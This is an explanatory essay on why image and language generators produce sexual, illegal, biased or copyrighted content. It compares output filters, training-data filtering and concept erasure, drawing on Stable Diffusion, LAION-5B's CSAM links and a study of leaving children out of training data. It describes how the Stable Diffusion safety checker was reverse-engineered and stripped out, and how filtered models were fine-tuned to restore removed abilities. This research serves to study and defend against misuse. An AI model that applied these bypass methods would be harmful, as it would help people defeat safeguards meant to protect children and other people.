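# Why general-purpose generative models produce sensitive, illegal, biased or copyrighted content, and the case for removing those capabilities after training

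## How general-purpose generators learn, and where their outputs can be limited

A general-purpose generator is a model trained on broad data that produces text, images or video for many uses. Chatbots use language models, while many image and video tools use diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Developers build both by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it can produce, until its outputs resemble a very large collection of text or pictures, much of it scraped from the web. The finished models can write software or illustrate a children's book, but they can also produce nude pictures of real people, portraits that follow social stereotypes, and near-copies of protected works. Developers never sought these capabilities, a term that here means any kind of output a model can produce when asked, intended or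 not.

Developers often block sensitive, illegal, biased or copyrighted outputs before they reach the user. Some researchers propose changing the trained model instead, so that it can no longer produce them. Judging that proposal requires knowing how these capabilities get into the model's weights.

### What training measures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed. The measure of error, called the loss, for a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

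$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 after "the cat sat on the", that token adds about 0.7 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training changes the weights, a little at a time, to bring the total down. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives this stage its usual name, pre-training, and contrasts it with post-training, the later adjustments that fit the model for useful tasks.

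The formula treats a token from an insult or somebody's home address exactly as it treats "mat". Minimising this loss brings the model's distribution of text as close as possible to that of the data (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026), so a model that perfectly fitted a corpus in which one sentence in fifty is abusive would write abuse at about the same rate. A clean corpus does not guarantee clean output either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that fitting a model to a distribution of text leads to false statements even when the training text contains none.

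A training loss distinguishes good text from bad only if the developer adds something to it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a separate classifier to score every training sentence for offensiveness. In the version that worked best, a marker for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" preceded each sentence during training, and the model then generated text from the "acceptable" marker. The average offensiveness score of the output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model had still learned from the offensive sentences, though, and the marker only steered it away from them.

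For images, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training procedure on which much later work builds. It takes a training image $x_0$, draws a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$: a trace of noise at step 1, almost nothing but noise at step 1,000. The network receives the mixture $x_t$ and the step number, and returns an estimate of the noise. The loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

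$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t, x_0, \epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right], \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, down to step 1. According to *Generative Models* (2026), predicting the noise is easier than predicting the picture because the noise has the same simple statistics at every step, whereas the picture is barely visible at most of them. A text-to-image model also takes the caption $c$ as input, so $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ and the rest of the loss is unchanged.

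Photographs of a harbour and of a murder are both arrays of numbers in this formula, and an error of a given size counts the same in either. Newer generators such as FLUX use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel along a straight line from noise to image. Its loss is also a squared error, with no term for what the image shows.

The caption needs help to have its full effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network with the condition (in their experiments a class label, in a text-to-image model the caption) randomly left out some of the time, so that it could estimate the noise both with and without it. During generation they combined the two estimates:

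$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

(The step number is omitted for brevity.) The difference between the two estimates is the caption's contribution. With $w = 0$, the caption has its ordinary influence. A larger $w$ multiplies that contribution, which improves the pictures' quality but reduces their variety. A program can also compute an unwanted concept's contribution in the same way and push the picture away from that concept.

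### Three routes to an unwanted capability

Both losses favour whatever is common in the data, so a common pattern tends to become a default. Clocks are a harmless example, because watch advertisements nearly always show 10:10. When Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image models for three clocks without naming a time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Even when the prompt gave other times in digits, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of the pictures. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 48% of the readable clocks from FLUX.2 showed 10:10 when the requested time varied. Cazzaniga presumes that the advertisements are the cause but did not trace it, and two of the models drew every requested time correctly, so the default is not inevitable. Common patterns in the training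 pictures plausibly produce stereotyped portraits in the same way.

A model can also memorise a particular item closely enough to reproduce it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, produced the first 25 digits of pi when given the prompt "3.14159" and 799 digits when given "pi is 3.14159". When the prompt also began with the opening digits of the constant *e*, the model produced 824. Someone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the model had memorised just 25 digits, and later claims that a model has lost an ability can be wrong for the same reason.

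A generator can also combine concepts that it learned separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained diffusion models on photographs of blonde people and photographs of people in eyeglasses. No photograph showed both, but the models produced blonde people in eyeglasses. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used drawings that varied in shape, colour and size, and found that a model's success on a new combination behaves like the product of its success on each property. At 50% on each of three properties the product is 12.5%, and at 95% it is 86%, so the ability to combine appears late in training and rather suddenly. This ability is also unreliable in large models. Okawa and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could vary the colour of lizards but not of pandas, where it tinted the background instead.

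Generators can combine concepts they learned separately, so deleting examples of unwanted content may not prevent a model from producing it. A developer can remove every picture of that content and still leave pictures of its components, each of which is harmless on its own and probably useful.

### What makes an output unwanted

"Harmful content" covers at least four complaints that call for different remedies. Sensitive material is the loosest category. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) include nudity, graphic violence and hate symbols in it, as things inappropriate for general audiences. An anatomy course needs nude images, however, so whether a picture is objectionable depends on who sees it, who appears in it and whether that person consented.

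Context matters less when content is illegal. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in most countries, and Kale and colleagues point out that US law also forbids generating it on purpose, so developers cannot test a safeguard by trying to make the model produce it. They have to test on harmless stand-ins or not at all. The tolerable failure rate is also lower, since a single image is an offence and can harm a particular child.

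Bias, by contrast, may not be visible in any single picture. If a model produces a hundred portraits of engineers and none are of women, the set is biased even though each portrait is unobjectionable on its own. The problem is how often men and women appear, and erasing "engineer" or "man" from the model would not correct that.

Whether an output infringes copyright depends on facts outside the output, namely whether there is an existing work, who owns it, and what licence or exception applies. The same picture of Batman may be lawful for the company that owns the character and unlawful for somebody else. Copyright generally protects particular works and characters, not a manner of painting, although papers on image generators often use the term "copyrighted styles". So a developer might have good reason to erase a character, but a much weaker legal reason to erase an artist's style.

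### Where developers can intervene

The earliest place to limit a model's outputs is the training data. Developers can remove documents or pictures that a classifier flags, but the model then loses everything else it would have learned from them. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph with a firearm in it, which also carries information about light, shadow, camera angle and the way objects touch. Developers also have to filter the data before anyone knows what will turn out to be a problem. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a new problem surfaces later, retraining on cleaned data costs too much to be practical.

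After training, developers can change the weights. This is called concept erasure in image generators and usually unlearning in language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes one general method, in which developers fine-tune the network (train it further on a small, chosen set of data) until its noise estimate for "Van Gogh" matches the original network's estimate for "artist". Such an edit may remove the ability from the weights, or it may only suppress the ability, leaving it in the weights but stopping it from showing. Legal and technical scholars both stress this distinction. Korbak and colleagues give reason to doubt that edits achieve removal, citing findings that it is hard to make large language models forget their training data, and harder as the models grow.

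A third option leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters the guidance formula during image generation, so that each step moves the image away from an unwanted concept. This takes little compute and is easy to adjust, but anyone who runs the model with their own software can easily leave it out.

The last method is the output filter, a separate program that checks prompts or finished outputs and blocks some of them. Filters can be updated quickly and don't require changing the model's weights. But Korbak and colleagues note that even the most effective filters miss a large amount of undesirable text. Rajan and colleagues add that when a model frequently produces unsafe images, repeatedly rejecting them and generating replacements is expensive. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its weights, users can also delete the filter.

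### The argument for removal

The case for taking capabilities out of the weights comes down to four premises:

1. A deployment, meaning the use of a model in a particular product or organisation, needs only some of the model's capabilities.
2. The capabilities it does not need carry costs.
3. Filters leave those capabilities in place.
4. Developers can remove them without much collateral damage, that is, without losing much of what they want to keep.

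The strength of this argument depends largely on the deployment. A furniture retailer that generates catalogue pictures can list what it needs, and that list won't include nudity or Batman. A company that runs a public chatbot can't write such a list, because its users make requests that nobody foresaw. The burdens also vary, and include legal exposure, running filters, and perhaps memory and computing power spent on parts of a network that the product never uses.

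Filters by definition leave the model's capability in place, but people dispute how much this matters. It may matter little to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and monitors traffic. It matters a great deal once the weights are public, but users can then also retrain the model, so an edit to the weights is useful only if it survives retraining as well as ordinary prompting.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Concept erasure assumes, as Xie and colleagues state openly, that concepts occupy at least partly separate places inside the network. But Rajan and colleagues stress that single neurons often contribute to several unrelated concepts, so an edit aimed at one concept can disturb others, and the risk rises with the number of concepts to remove.

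Researchers usually measure the damage with two automatic scores. FID (Fréchet inception distance) passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes how far apart the summaries lie:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

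with $r$ for the real images and $g$ for the generated ones. Lower is better. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, to measure how well an image matches its prompt, and there higher is better.

Zhang and colleagues erased film and comic-book characters from a version of FLUX that started with an FID of 40.4 and a CLIP score of 0.31. An earlier method, concept ablation, cut the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the character from 100% to 11%, but it severely damaged the model, raising FID to 96.5 and lowering the CLIP score to 0.19. Zhang and colleagues' own method cut the share to 10% with an FID of 44.4 and no loss in CLIP score. It did less well on guns, knives and drugs, which the classifier still found in 43% of the pictures.

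However, both scores are averages over thousands of everyday prompts. Kim and Qi warn that erasing Van Gogh's style may also alter how a model imitates other artists of the period, but damage to a few artists' styles would barely change either score.

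## Stable Diffusion: sexual and illegal images learned from scraped data

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight text-to-image model that the startup Stability AI and several partners released in August 2022. They trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset that outsiders could search. Researchers could therefore trace unwanted images from the web to the training data and then to the model's outputs, which is impossible when a developer keeps its data secret. The versions discussed here are no longer current, but they remain unusually well documented.

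### A dataset of captioned links

LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes datasets for machine learning, and Stability AI was one of its sponsors. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted image links that came with alt-text, the description a page supplies for blind readers or for when a picture fails to load. They downloaded the pictures and dropped those with very short text or very small files. Then they used CLIP to convert each picture and its text into vectors, and scored how well the two matched by the cosine of the angle between them. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. The filtering cut about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. LAION published the links and captions,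 not the pictures.

A pornographic picture with an accurate caption passes this test. The team labelled such pictures and left them in the dataset, partly to encourage research on cleaning datasets. For sexual content, they used a small neural network that reads CLIP vectors and scores each picture from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pictures more likely to be unsafe. They gathered 682,000 training examples in five classes, and counted three of the classes ("porn", "hentai" and "sexy") as unsafe. A second classifier, Q16, labelled violence and other degrading content. The team did try to delete illegal material, also using CLIP vectors.

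The sexual-content classifier flagged 3% of the pictures, or about 175 million if that share holds for the whole dataset. An earlier version had caught 96.45% of the unsafe pictures in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. If the final version missed unsafe pictures at the same rate, it would have left around six million unlabelled. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the labels were imperfect and recommended the dataset for academic research only.

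Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION's data, using first the whole English part and then two selections, one of high-resolution pictures and one of pictures that a program had rated as attractive. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), they did not exclude the labelled images.

### What the audits found

Researchers had warned about this kind of data before Stable Diffusion existed. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, and found pictures and captions containing rape, pornography, malign stereotypes and racist slurs. In response, LAION improved its labelling for the larger dataset.

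Schramowski and colleagues traced one stereotype from the data into the model. They searched the English part of LAION-5B for the 100 pictures closest to the phrase "japanese body", and 90% of them showed explicit nudity. The average for 50 countries was 22%. They then used the same phrase for each country to generate 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion, and counted the nudes with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of just over a third. The phrase could equally describe a medical diagram. The model's default for Japan apparently came from what English-language websites most often show beside the word "japanese".

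The most serious finding came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported that LAION-5B included links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared the dataset's entries with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images, and also analysed the pictures themselves. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of a file, while a perceptual hash can also match a resized or lightly edited one. The published counts differ with the standard of proof. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images, while Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION 5B, a relaunch of the popular dataset* counts more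 than 1,008 links to material classed as CSAM or "likely CSAM". Thiel had flagged more than 3,000 suspected items and thought the true number was far higher, since the search had covered only a small part of the dataset.

LAION took the dataset offline. It said that it distributed only links and had filtered for illegal content before publication, but the filters evidently missed some. The point about links is also weaker than it sounds, because training an image generator requires downloading the images. Thiel told the news site 404 Media, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

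A thousand links among 5.85 billion is about one in six million. Each matters because the picture records a crime against a child, but these links are probably not the main reason Stable Diffusion could produce such images. The data also contained many ordinary pictures of children and many of naked adults, and a generator can combine the two.

LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It had worked with Stanford and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which hold lists of hashes and links. LAION removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with these lists, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. The lists contain only material that somebody has already reported, so LAION described the new dataset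 as free of *known* links to suspected CSAM.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report had recommended that distributors withdraw those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, one of Stability AI's partners, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at about the time of LAION's re-release. This was two years after the first version of Stable Diffusion came out, and the removal could not delete copies on people's own computers.

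### How often the model produced inappropriate pictures

To test Stable Diffusion on prompts written by real users, Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica, a website that collected prompts and the resulting images. They used 26 keywords, such as "bullying", "nudity" and "theft", in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they took the prompts behind the 250 closest images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, which they named Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. *Empty SPACE* (2026) calls I2P the most popular benchmark for prompts about nudity.

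The team generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without safety measures. They counted a picture as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or if NudeNet found exposed genitalia. By that standard, 39% were inappropriate. The share ranged from 34% for both harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images, and was 35% for sexual content.

These figures do not represent everyday use, because the team picked prompts whose attached pictures resembled the keywords, which made inappropriate images much more likely. Q16 also flags some harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate of their combined test at roughly 9%, and subtracting that would leave about 30%.

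Perspective, a service that scores text for abusive language, rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, and a prompt's toxicity was only weakly related to what the picture showed. A list of forbidden insults would therefore have blocked very little. But a low toxicity score does not show that the result surprised the user, because a prompt can ask politely for a nude. I2P includes both prompts that ask for such images and prompts that produce them unasked, and the 39% figure does not separate the two.

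Schramowski and colleagues also tested a remedy that steers the image away from a written list of unwanted concepts at each step of generation, using the guidance formula in reverse. Its strongest setting cut the share of flagged images from 39% to 9%, about the rate of false alarms. The method relies on what the model has learned about how nudity or violence looks, so they advised against removing all such material from the training data.

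### The safety checker

Stable Diffusion did come with an output filter, though its developers hardly documented it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did. The checker takes a finished picture, converts it into a CLIP vector $v$, and compares it with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each of which represents an unwanted concept. It blacks out the picture if, for any one of them,

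$$\cos(v, c_i) > \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that concept. Three more vectors represent children. When a picture comes close to one of these, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds, so it blocks sexual content more readily if a child seems to be present.

The developers had published the vectors without the words behind them, to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concerned sex or nudity. The checker did not screen for violence or gore, even in pictures of children. It also blocked some harmless pictures, including 8 of 15 showing Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but it blocked none when the prompt named Joe Biden or just said "a man".

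A better classifier could have fixed those faults, but the checker would still have been separate from the model. People who ran the model on their own machines could remove the checker, and some did. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's public image generator returned pictures the checker would have withheld, apparently without restriction.

The checker could still help someone building a children's drawing app avoid accidental nudity, but it could not stop a person who wanted sexual pictures of a classmate from making them.

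### Stable Diffusion 2: filtering before training

Rando and colleagues thought that careful selection of the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter. Stability AI tried this in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained from scratch. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes a chat in which the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not safely contain both children and explicit content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." (NSFW, "not safe for work", means explicit material.) He was assuming that a model trained on both would combine them.

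Stability AI chose to remove the explicit pictures using LAION's classifier, with the cut-off set at an unsafe score of 0.1. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls this cut-off conservative. It excluded even a picture with a score of 0.15, which the classifier rated as far more likely to be safe than unsafe.

Explicit output fell in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 but did not disappear. Schramowski and colleagues repeated their tests on version 2.0. *MACE* (2024), a paper on concept erasure, later tested version 2.1 on all the I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected.

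| Measure | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for the unsafe score | none | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Flagged pictures, sexual I2P prompts (Schramowski and colleagues) | 35% | 29% | – |
| Flagged pictures, all I2P prompts (Schramowski and colleagues) | 39% | 40% | – |
| Nude pictures, "[country] body" prompts (Schramowski and colleagues) | 36% | 12% | – |
| Exposed body parts of all kinds (*MACE*) | 743 | – | 586 |
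| Exposed female breasts (*MACE*) | 266 | – | 177 |

The filter seems to have worked best where the model had produced nudity by default, without being asked. The "body" prompts produced nudes a third as often as before. The filter had much less effect on the sexual prompts in I2P, though Q16's false alarms may hide some of the improvement. The overall rate did not change, which is unsurprising because the filter left violence and hate in the data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity. A manual check for that paper found a 60% reduction in male genitalia.

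The comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the part of the system that turns a prompt into numbers for the image network. According to Schramowski and colleagues, nobody had filtered the new encoder's training data for sexual content. The new encoder may account for some of the difference between the versions and some of the nudity that remained.

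Users also immediately found it harder to generate celebrities, and adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy painter whose name had been popular in prompts, no longer worked. Many assumed that Stability AI had deleted artists' work to avoid lawsuits, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, considered a legal motive a reasonable guess. Mostaque denied that the company had deleted anything. He attributed the change to the new encoder, because the old one, from OpenAI, had learned from data with many more celebrities and artists in it. If he was right, the filter did not cause these losses.

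Stability AI conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. The classifier had evidently rejected many harmless photographs. Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks of version 2.0. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the company made it by training version 2.0 further with the cut-off raised to 0.98, so that the filter removed only pictures the classifier rated almost certainly unsafe. The company reported better anatomy and said that the filter still removed adult content.

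Later papers have not clearly distinguished between these two versions. *MACE* cites the fall from 743 to 586 as evidence that training on curated data brings only a minor improvement, and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) calls simple dataset filtering insufficient. Both tested version 2.1, so their results mostly concern a very lenient filter. The totals in *MACE* also include armpits, bellies and feet. Version 2.0 is the fairer test of strict filtering, and its results are mixed.

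Filtering the training data was harder to get around than the safety checker, which users could simply leave out. To restore the missing ability, they had to train the model further. Mostaque told critics that they were free to fine-tune it on explicit images, and remarked that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. A volunteer project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for such fine-tuning. Others stayed with the older versions, and at the end of 2023 Thiel still described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

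Developers of current open-weight models still filter their training data, but they no longer rely on that alone. Black Forest Labs says it filtered explicit content and known CSAM out of the training data for its FLUX.2 model, then fine-tuned the model against such outputs before release. Researchers have also since tried Mostaque's other option, keeping the explicit pictures and removing the pictures of children.

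## Leaving children out of the training data: a test of prevention

If a developer keeps pictures of children out of the training data, the finished image generator might be unable to produce CSAM and would not need editing afterwards. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed as many pictures of children as they could from two datasets, trained models on the rest, and measured how hard it was to generate a picture of a child anyway. The result also matters for removal after training, because an edit can at best make a model behave as if it had never seen the concept.

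### Why deleting illegal images is not enough

A model trained on a dataset free of CSAM can still produce it by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) therefore recommends keeping the two kinds of material apart. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, wrote the guidance with All Tech Is Human and several companies. The guidance asks developers of open models to make "best efforts" to leave children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

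Ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, joined the initiative in April 2024 (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Stability AI made a firmer commitment than Meta. Its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to the separation in its image, video and audio models, whereas Meta (2024) adopted the principles "to be applied as appropriate". A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) still called for more companies to act against such combinations.

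A developer can follow this advice by removing either explicit images or images of children from the training data. Stability AI had removed explicit images for Stable Diffusion 2. Creţu and colleagues removed images of children, partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They also considered removing all images of people. An earlier team had done that for the model GLIDE and afterwards could not get it to draw anyone. However, a generator that cannot draw people is of little use as a general product.

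### Counting attempts

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testing cannot prove that a model will never produce a given picture. Creţu and colleagues therefore asked how many attempts a user would need. They set this up as a game of the kind cryptographers use to define security: the user may first alter the model, then submits a prompt, and wins if the picture shows what the user wanted. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. The number of attempts needed to succeed with probability $\alpha$ is then

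$$Q_\alpha = \min\{n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha\} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil$$

They set $\alpha$ at 95%. Suppose a model draws a clock at the requested time in one picture out of five. Thirteen attempts give a 94.5% chance of at least one correct clock and fourteen give 95.6%, so $Q$ is 14. If only one picture in a hundred is correct, $Q$ is 299.

A graphics processor makes a picture in seconds, so even 299 attempts are a small obstacle. The full criterion for a secure model is

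$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time it takes to alter the model, $t_2$ the time to make and judge one picture, and $t_{\max}$ a period that the developer considers long enough, for example 20 years. At ten seconds a picture, and with no alteration, that would require a $Q$ of about 63 million.

### Finding the pictures of children

The team counted any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including paintings and pictures that show only part of a body. They compared more than 20 detection methods on two sets of hand-labelled pictures. One set held 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images, and the other held 2,000 from LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M in which a program had detected faces. Some methods estimated ages from faces, and others used a model that can answer questions about images. Others used only the caption, checking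 it with a list of up to 556 terms or a language model.

No method found every picture with children. On CC3M, the best caption method found 59% of them, the best image method 88%, and the best combination of the two 94%. That combination also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. On LAION-Face, the best method found 92%, but running it on the whole dataset would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. The team used the CC3M combination instead, which found 87%.

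The filter removed 27% of CC3M, although only about 7% of its pictures show children. By these estimates, roughly three out of four removed pictures had no child in them, and some 9,800 pictures of children remained. If children were equally common in the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.3 billion image-text pairs, the same detection rate would leave about ten million pictures of children.

Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing even 99.9% of the pictures of children would stop a model from learning to generate CSAM. In a dataset of that size, about 160,000 such pictures would remain. That is far more than remained in CC3M but a far smaller share of the data, and it is unclear whether the number or the share matters more.

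### Prompting the filtered models

For each dataset, the team trained one model on all the pictures and another on the filtered set. They used the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion and kept the starting weights, the order of the data and the random noise the same within each pair, so any difference should come from the filter. They trained only the image network from scratch and used a pretrained text encoder, as is usual.

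A picture of a child wearing glasses served as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. At least three raters from an online panel of 1,135 judged each picture. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident of seeing a child in glasses.

| Measure | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
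| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child pictures that the filter found | 94% | 87% |
| Child pictures left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed, prompts written by the team | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed, prompts refined by a program | 9 | 7 |
| Attempts needed after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | one more | the same |
| Average perceived age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
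| Average perceived age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average perceived age, filtered and fine-tuned model | 11.3 | 9.9 |

With the team's own prompts, the filter lowered raters' confidence that they were looking at a child in glasses by more than two points on a seven-point scale. But a user still needed at most 12 attempts to get such a picture, which corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt.

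The children in the successful pictures looked about fifteen on average, twice as old as those from the unfiltered models, so the filter suppressed images of young children more than the count of attempts suggests. But US law treats everyone under 18 as a minor for this purpose, so a sexual picture of a fifteen-year-old is still CSAM.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection to closed models, which users can only prompt. That seems right about filtering by itself, but the figure of 12 should not be applied to CSAM. A child in glasses is an ordinary subject, and some of the pictures that the filter missed probably showed one. The experiment is therefore a less strict test of whether models can combine concepts than the one by Kale and colleagues, whose training data included no blonde people in eyeglasses. CSAM is also more complex than the stand-in, which tests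 only pictures with faces and leaves out body poses. If a model's success rate on a combination is roughly the product of its success rates on the parts, as Okawa and colleagues found with simple shapes, a more complex scene should take more attempts.

The small size of the models probably biases the result the other way. The team expects models trained on billions of pictures to need fewer attempts, because they generalise better and the filter would miss more children. They cite the drop from 12 attempts on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face. But LAION-Face consists of pictures with faces, and the filter also found a smaller share of its children, so the size of the dataset may explain little of the drop.

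Closed services can also check prompts and outputs and suspend accounts, and each extra attempt gives those checks another chance to catch misuse. The team did not test these safeguards together with data filtering, and doubts that small barriers deter people who are already willing to break the law.

Better evidence may come from direct tests. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes new legislation that will let authorised organisations test whether models can generate such material, under strict conditions.

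### Retraining the filtered models

Filtering appears even less effective for open-weight models, and the evidence for this is stronger. The team fine-tuned each filtered model on 1,000 pictures of children, not selected for glasses. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more than its own. The children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, so fine-tuning did not fully undo the effect of filtering. When the team instead adapted models to depict particular children, filtering made no significant difference, but this comparison used only three children and five raters from the team.

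A better detector might not have helped. To imitate a perfect filter, the team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that was certainly missing from the training data because it was released in November 2022, after the model was trained. Neither the name nor 20 written descriptions produced a picture of it. After the team fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

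The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which could have helped the model, so the team repeated the test with the letters scrambled. Fine-tuning only the image network now taught the model the character, but the model could not reliably add glasses. When the team also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 out of 100 pictures were correct.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not learned the concept of Sprigatito. Completely erasing a concept would leave a model in much the same position, and a user with suitable pictures could teach it the concept again. Even complete removal would therefore not by itself make an open-weight model resistant to retraining. Pictures are easy to find when the missing concept is "child", but finding enough might be difficult for a subject that few people have photographed.

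Creţu and colleagues write that filtering gives open-weight models "no protection". Taken literally, this is a slight overstatement, because filtering still weakens the model for someone who only types prompts. But the claim is fair by their own standard, which is that altering an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, since fine-tuning takes far less.

### Playgrounds and mothers

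Thorn had warned that cleaning datasets too thoroughly could make a model lose other abilities. CMMD, an automatic score of overall image quality, showed little sign of this, changing significantly in only two of eight comparisons. But the score averages over many subjects, so the team also had the models generate 50 pictures for each of the single-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman", and showed them to raters.

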